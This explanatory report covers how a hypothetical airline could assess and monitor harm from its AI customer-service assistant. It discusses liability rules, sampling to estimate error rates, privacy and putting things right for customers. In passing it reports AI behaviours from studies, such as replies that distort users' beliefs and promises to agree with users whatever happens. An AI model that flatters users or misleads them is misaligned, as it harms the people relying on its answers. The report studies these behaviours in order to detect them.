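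Violators would have to repay the people they harmed and pay fines, from $525 for a first violation up to $3,500 for repeat offenders. Repayment could easily cost the airline more than a fine, unless the city treated each affected customer as a separate violation. For example, repaying nine customers who lost $400 each would cost $3,600, which is more than the top fine.

Under a more general clause in the draft, which could matter even more, having relied on a technology would be no defence to violating any law or rule that the department enforces. Brinsa notes that the department and two other city agencies had already said in September that companies can't escape responsibility for a deceptive claim "because it was generated by a chatbot". The department has also sued the car-shopping site CarGurus, partly over a misleading AI chatbot. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law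 firm WilmerHale, advises clients to expect more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement.

An airline may be an exception, because a US law from 1978 stops states and cities from enforcing rules related to an airline's prices, routes or services. In 1992 the Supreme Court relied on that law to block state guidelines on how airlines advertise fares. The example airline would therefore have a serious argument that the city's rules don't apply to it, but a hotel or pharmacy with the same assistant would not.

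### Can a written assessment do more harm than good?

Critics of mandatory assessments worry that companies will treat them as forms to complete. Canada's questionnaire can encourage this. It converts answers about a system's possible impact into a percentage and assigns one of four levels. A department that also earns at least 80% of the available points for risk-reducing measures gets a 15% reduction in its impact score. A system that scores 55% is in the third level, where a person must make the final decision. The reduction lowers its score to about 47%, which puts it in the second level, where the system may decide alone. Good safeguards deserve some credit, but the reduction also gives a department that wants full automation a strong reason to report more of them.

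Outside scrutiny can push companies to assess risks more thoroughly. In October 2023 the UK's data protection regulator issued a preliminary notice against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, because it did not think Snap had properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot My AI. Snap produced a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024, satisfied with the review and the safeguards. The case is good evidence that a regulator may read an assessment and reject it, but weaker evidence that My AI's users became safer, because the regulator judged compliance and did not count harms.

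The opposite worry is that an honest assessment will be used against the company that wrote it. If an airline records that "about six customers a month will lose money", those customers' lawyers can use the record as evidence. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire, partly because Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and had put off cheap repairs.

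*Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (W. Kip Viscusi, 2000) offers some support for this fear. In experiments with almost 500 people eligible for jury service, participants tended to punish a hypothetical company for weighing the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Companies that had put a higher value on a life could face larger awards. Participants judged written scenarios, not real trials, and punitive damages are rare in Europe. Still, the airline's lawyers would have good reason to object to a spreadsheet that values a serious injury at $600,000.

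If the airline doesn't write an assessment, a court could still learn from complaints, chat logs and testers' emails that staff knew about the false rule, and the airline would have nothing to show that it had tried to fix it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

Failing to complete a required data protection assessment can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once an injured person has presented a plausible case. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

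A missing document is much weaker evidence when there was no clear duty to produce it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. But the law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so outsiders could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it. The example airline has no general duty to assess wrong refund answers, so a customer's lawyer could argue only that a careful company would have assessed them.

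Some companies have lawyers commission the assessment so that legal privilege keeps it confidential. This can protect frank discussion but also makes it harder to share the findings with the engineers and call-centre workers who need them. In the United States, a company that relies on a privileged assessment to show how careful it was usually has to give up at least part of the privilege.

The airline is most exposed if its assessment identifies a serious risk and no later entry shows what anyone did about it. If testing finds an answer about oxygen that could injure a passenger, the record should give the date when the airline sent oxygen questions to the medical desk, or name the person who decided not to and give their reasons.

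## Watching for harm after release

Suppose the airline releases its assistant with a feature that quotes policy text, which cut wrong refund answers to 0.5% in testing. Two months later, a software update breaks the feature and nobody notices. The model goes back to writing refund rules in its own words, and the share of wrong refund answers returns to 3%. Each month 120 customers get a wrong answer, and 36 of them lose $400 each. The airline needs a way to detect this within weeks, preferably before a customer files a tribunal claim.

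### Why alarms and ratings miss wrong answers

Security monitoring looks for signs of an attacker, such as repeated failed logins or attempts to override the assistant's instructions. It raises no alarm when a grieving customer asks one polite question, is given a false rule and types "thank you". The conversation also scores well on the measures product teams usually watch, which *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* lists as completion rates, response times and satisfaction scores.

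Complaints and corrections in the chat would have revealed only 12% of the failures in that study's 100,000 conversations with old versions of ChatGPT, according to a language model's count. The researchers then had four newer models answer 2,000 of the same questions. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most failures were still invisible. The finding that most were invisible is weaker evidence than the 12% figure, because each test ended with the model's answer and no user could object.

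Good ratings can be misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. Ratings were above average even when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the conversation, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A customer who was told a false refund rule would have no reason for regret until long after giving the rating.

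Software can detect some dissatisfaction that users don't express directly. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this from users' messages in conversations where 17.8% of the labels were "dissatisfied". On a measure where random guessing would score 17.8%, the models scored up to 15 percentage points higher. That is a modest improvement over guessing, and it doesn't help with customers who are mistaken but satisfied.

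### Six sources of evidence

| Source | What the airline can learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Which losses made somebody write in | People who give up, or never learn that the assistant was wrong |
| Reversed decisions, such as a refused refund that a manager later pays | Where the airline accepts that it made a mistake | Customers who accept the first refusal |
| Staff corrections | Errors that workers recognise | Errors that workers believe and pass on |
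| Sampled conversations | How often answers are wrong | What customers did next |
| Follow-up contact | Whether customers acted on an answer and what they lost | People who don't reply, and losses they haven't discovered |
| Outside incident reports | Kinds of harm the airline hasn't considered | Small private losses |

If one harmed customer in ten complains, 36 losses a month produce about four complaints a month. Before the update, with six losses a month, the airline would have received about seven complaints a year. An airline that handles hundreds of refund complaints could easily overlook even this large a rise, especially if staff file them all under "refund refused". The airline also cannot estimate the number of people harmed by multiplying four by ten unless it has measured what share of them complain. If only one in thirty does, four complaints mean that about 120 people were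 harmed.

Refused claims are a better source. If two-thirds of the people who lose money ask for it back, as assumed earlier, the airline would receive 24 such claims a month. It could match each refused claim with the customer's earlier conversations, and ask on the claim form who told them they were eligible. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) goes further and recommends a permanent channel for people to report harm they believe a particular AI system caused them. This would pick up harms that no existing form covers, but it would still depend on people realising that the system was at fault.

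Corrections by call-centre staff can also be hard to interpret. If workers report 20 errors in January and 5 in June, the assistant may have improved or the workers may have stopped checking. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls the second possibility *calibration debt*. After a run of satisfactory answers, people rely on a system more than they should, and serious errors are too rare to correct this overreliance. The paper argues for this effect but doesn't measure it. The airline can check for it by repeating its planted-error test on staff every year.

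Outside reports are mainly useful for ideas about what to look for. People voluntarily submit the reports behind MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, and MIT advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses such databases only to set a minimum for the amount of harm. Even counting the entries can mislead, because some describe many people at once. In that paper's case study of chatbots and self-harm, a search found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 2025 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations.

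### Reading a sample of conversations

Staff have to read conversations to measure the error rate. Suppose they pick 400 of the month's 4,000 refund conversations at random, check them against the refunds department's current rules, and find 12 errors. The error rate is then 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%, or roughly 70 to 210 wrong answers that month. The range is wide, but it rules out the 0.5% error rate from testing. At five minutes per conversation, the review takes about 33 hours.

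The airline should decide in advance how many errors will trigger an investigation. At an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 400 conversations contains two errors on average, and six or more would turn up by chance about once in five years of monthly reviews. At 3%, a monthly review would find six or more about 98% of the time. If staff read 100 conversations a week instead of 400 at the end of the month, they would probably find six errors in about two weeks, which halves the number of people who get the false rule before the threshold is reached.

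Oxygen errors are too rare and too serious for the same approach. As in the tests before release, staff should sample by topic. They could read every oxygen conversation, a tenth of the refund conversations and a thin slice of everything else. These results are illustrative:

| Topic | Conversations | Read | Each one read represents | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
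| Refunds | 4,000 | 400 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Everything else | 195,800 | 400 | 489.5 | 2 | 979 |

Multiplying the errors found in each row by the number of conversations each one represents gives a total of 1,100 errors, or 0.55% of all conversations, rather than the 1.5% implied by the raw count. The estimate of 979 is based on only two errors and could plausibly be from about 270 to 3,500, so the airline shouldn't draw strong conclusions from its monthly changes.

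This works only if the airline can tell which conversations are about oxygen. The assistant passes the oxygen questions it recognises to the medical desk, so the dangerous ones are those it doesn't recognise. A review that uses the same software to sort conversations will put those under "everything else". The airline could also search for words such as "cylinder" and "breathless", and ask check-in staff to report every cylinder they take away. If an oxygen error turned up among the other topics, it would represent about 490 conversations, which is more than all the oxygen questions in a month. Staff should investigate it at once and not worry about the estimate.

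Reviewers of the staff version would have to listen to some calls, because its log contains what the worker read but not what the caller heard.

### Large studies of real conversations

AI companies have used language models to examine far more conversations than people could read. Anthropic's study, by Sharma and colleagues, covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for *disempowerment*, which they define as holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's values. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the rest, from none to severe.

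Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred. Some users, for example, sent a message that Claude had drafted and later told Claude "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a decision seldom return to the chat to mention it. The 95% interval around the first figure, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling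 error and not for conversations that the model misclassified.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It estimates that 0.15%, including some of the same people, have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, which would make these groups at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because people already in distress also use it.

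OpenAI gives few details of how it made these estimates, and warns that small differences in method can change them considerably. It also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. When events are this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as in the example of the AI judge that graded the airline's answers.

In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) classified over 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 by what the user wanted. About 40% asked for general information, and nearly one in five concerned a particular person's symptoms, test results or conditions. In one in seven of these personal conversations, that person was someone other than the user, such as a child or parent. Questions about symptoms and emotional health rose in the evening and at night, when clinics are mostly closed. The study did not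 rate Copilot's answers, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that they could observe questions but not outcomes, so the results are about exposure. An airline could similarly count how many people ask about bereavement fares after its phone lines close.

These rates don't support a ranking of the three companies, because Anthropic reports a share of conversations, OpenAI reports a share of weekly users, and Microsoft breaks down only health conversations.

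Researchers outside the companies can collect conversations by asking users to share them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 health conversations. A language model rated about one in five as high-risk. The researchers then gave it details that some users had revealed in earlier conversations, such as an ulcer or recent surgery. With these details, it rated as high-risk about a quarter of the conversations it had previously rated low-risk. Fitness advice, which had seemed among the safest subjects, became one of the riskiest. The airline's reviewers could likewise underestimate the risk of a baggage answer if they don't see that the passenger's booking mentions oxygen.

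One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, but they did not check how many risky answers the model had missed. They did not know whether anybody's health got worse.

### What a classifier can show

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) argues that companies should use classifiers (software that sorts items into categories) to look for risky behaviour by the AI, not to label conversations as harmful. Psychological harm depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations, so the text of one reply can't establish it. An affectionate reply might be harmless to one person and deepen another's isolation.

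The team chose eight behaviours, including claims to have emotions and promises to agree with the user whatever happens. In its best system, a model that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies and a language model confirms or rejects each one. The system's flags were correct 86% of the time and it found 76% of the real cases, averaged across the eight behaviours, on test replies that a person had labelled.

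Those results don't show how common the behaviours are among a company's own users. When Akpinar and colleagues ran four detectors on about 10,000 replies from ordinary conversations, the share flagged ranged from 0.4% to 3.8%. A company that switched detectors could report a large rise or fall in risk with no change in its AI, so it should run both on the same conversations before replacing one. Detectors can also miss risks that only appear over several messages because, as OpenAI notes, signals can be spread out or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation.

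At the airline, a classifier could flag every reply that gives a refund deadline that isn't in the current policy. This would show how often the assistant made a false statement about deadlines. To find out whether anyone lost money, the airline would have to check bookings and claims or ask customers. If flags fall by half after a fix, losses have probably fallen too, but not necessarily by half, because the remaining errors may be the most convincing ones.

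### The privacy cost

Reviewing conversations can also harm people. Customers tell the assistant about deaths, illnesses and travel dates, and some of what they type is about relatives who never agreed to have their information read. A reviewer who knows a customer could learn something the customer has told nobody else.

To protect privacy, Microsoft's Copilot study automatically removed names, addresses, account numbers and similar details. A language model then briefly summarized each conversation, and the researchers analyzed only the summaries. Anthropic's researchers used Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and describes each group. Akpinar and colleagues suggest running detectors only on the AI's replies, testing the detectors on synthetic or public conversations, encrypting the results, restricting access to the results and deleting them when they are no longer needed.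 In the donation study, a program on each participant's computer removed personal details before the upload.

Each method also removes information that a reviewer might need. A summary such as "the customer asked about bereavement fares and the assistant explained the policy" could describe a right or a wrong answer. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that their summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations. A reviewer who sees only the assistant's reply could spot an invented deadline, but might not realise that "yes, if it weighs under 10 kilograms" was about an oxygen cylinder.

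The airline could run automated checks on all conversations and let a few trained people read the sample, with names and booking numbers replaced by codes. A separate team would hold the key that links codes to customers. Destroying that key would protect privacy better, but the airline could no longer repay anyone it had misinformed. It also needs to keep the logs long enough for customers to discover errors. If it deletes them after 30 days, the evidence will be gone before a customer who trusted a false 90-day rule finds out it was false.

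### When to reopen the assessment

Some changes can make earlier test results unreliable even if monitoring shows no problem:

| Event | What the airline should check again |
|---|---|
| A new model | Error rates, and whether people still notice errors |
| A new tool, such as the power to approve refunds | What happens if the assistant acts on its own mistake |
| A new refund rule | Whether the document store has the new page before the rule takes effect |
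| A new language | Error rates, and whether the assistant still recognises oxygen questions |
| A new group of users, such as travel agents | Who could lose money, since one agent may repeat an error to dozens of clients |
| Several similar errors | Their common cause, and who else got the same answer |

A newer model isn't always safer. In the donated conversations, the share rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't say why. Newer models may refuse less often, and people may have started to ask them harder questions. The airline should not assume that an upgrade with better benchmark scores will give its customers better answers.

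Some events need only a partial reassessment. Rewording a baggage page might require 50 test questions and an hour's work, while giving the system the power to approve refunds would require a new analysis of causes. The airline should also rerun a fixed set of questions every week, because a supplier may change a model without notice.

### Finding the people affected and putting things right

Once the airline discovers the broken quoting feature, it should turn off refund answers or send those questions to staff until it has a fix. It then has to find everyone who got a wrong answer, including those who didn't complain. A language model can search all refund conversations since the update was released for deadlines and conditions that were not in the policy at the time, and staff can check each match.

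If the airline catches the fault after two weeks, about 60 customers will have received a wrong answer. On the earlier assumptions, 36 will act on it and 18 will lose money. The airline should contact all 60 quickly, because some won't have booked yet and a correction could still prevent a loss. It can contact those who entered a booking reference and put a notice in the chat window for the others. For the staff version, the airline can look up which booking the worker had open and contact that passenger. Messages about a bereavement or an illness should leave out the details, since other people may read the same email account.

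Customers who relied on a false promise should get what the assistant promised, without having to prove what they were thinking when they booked. Paying all 18 customers would cost $7,200. The airline should also refund any extra costs, such as a fee for changing a flight.

A policy of honouring promises doesn't help someone who was wrongly told that there is no bereavement discount. That customer has no promise to rely on and probably won't file a claim, so the airline has to find them in the logs and offer the money. If the customer missed the funeral, the airline can only apologise and explain what went wrong.

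Staff can ask everyone they contact whether they acted on the answer and what it cost them. The airline could use the replies to check its assumptions that 60% of people act on a false refund rule and that half of those lose money. People who lost nothing may be less likely to reply, so the airline should record how many didn't answer and not assume that those who did are typical.
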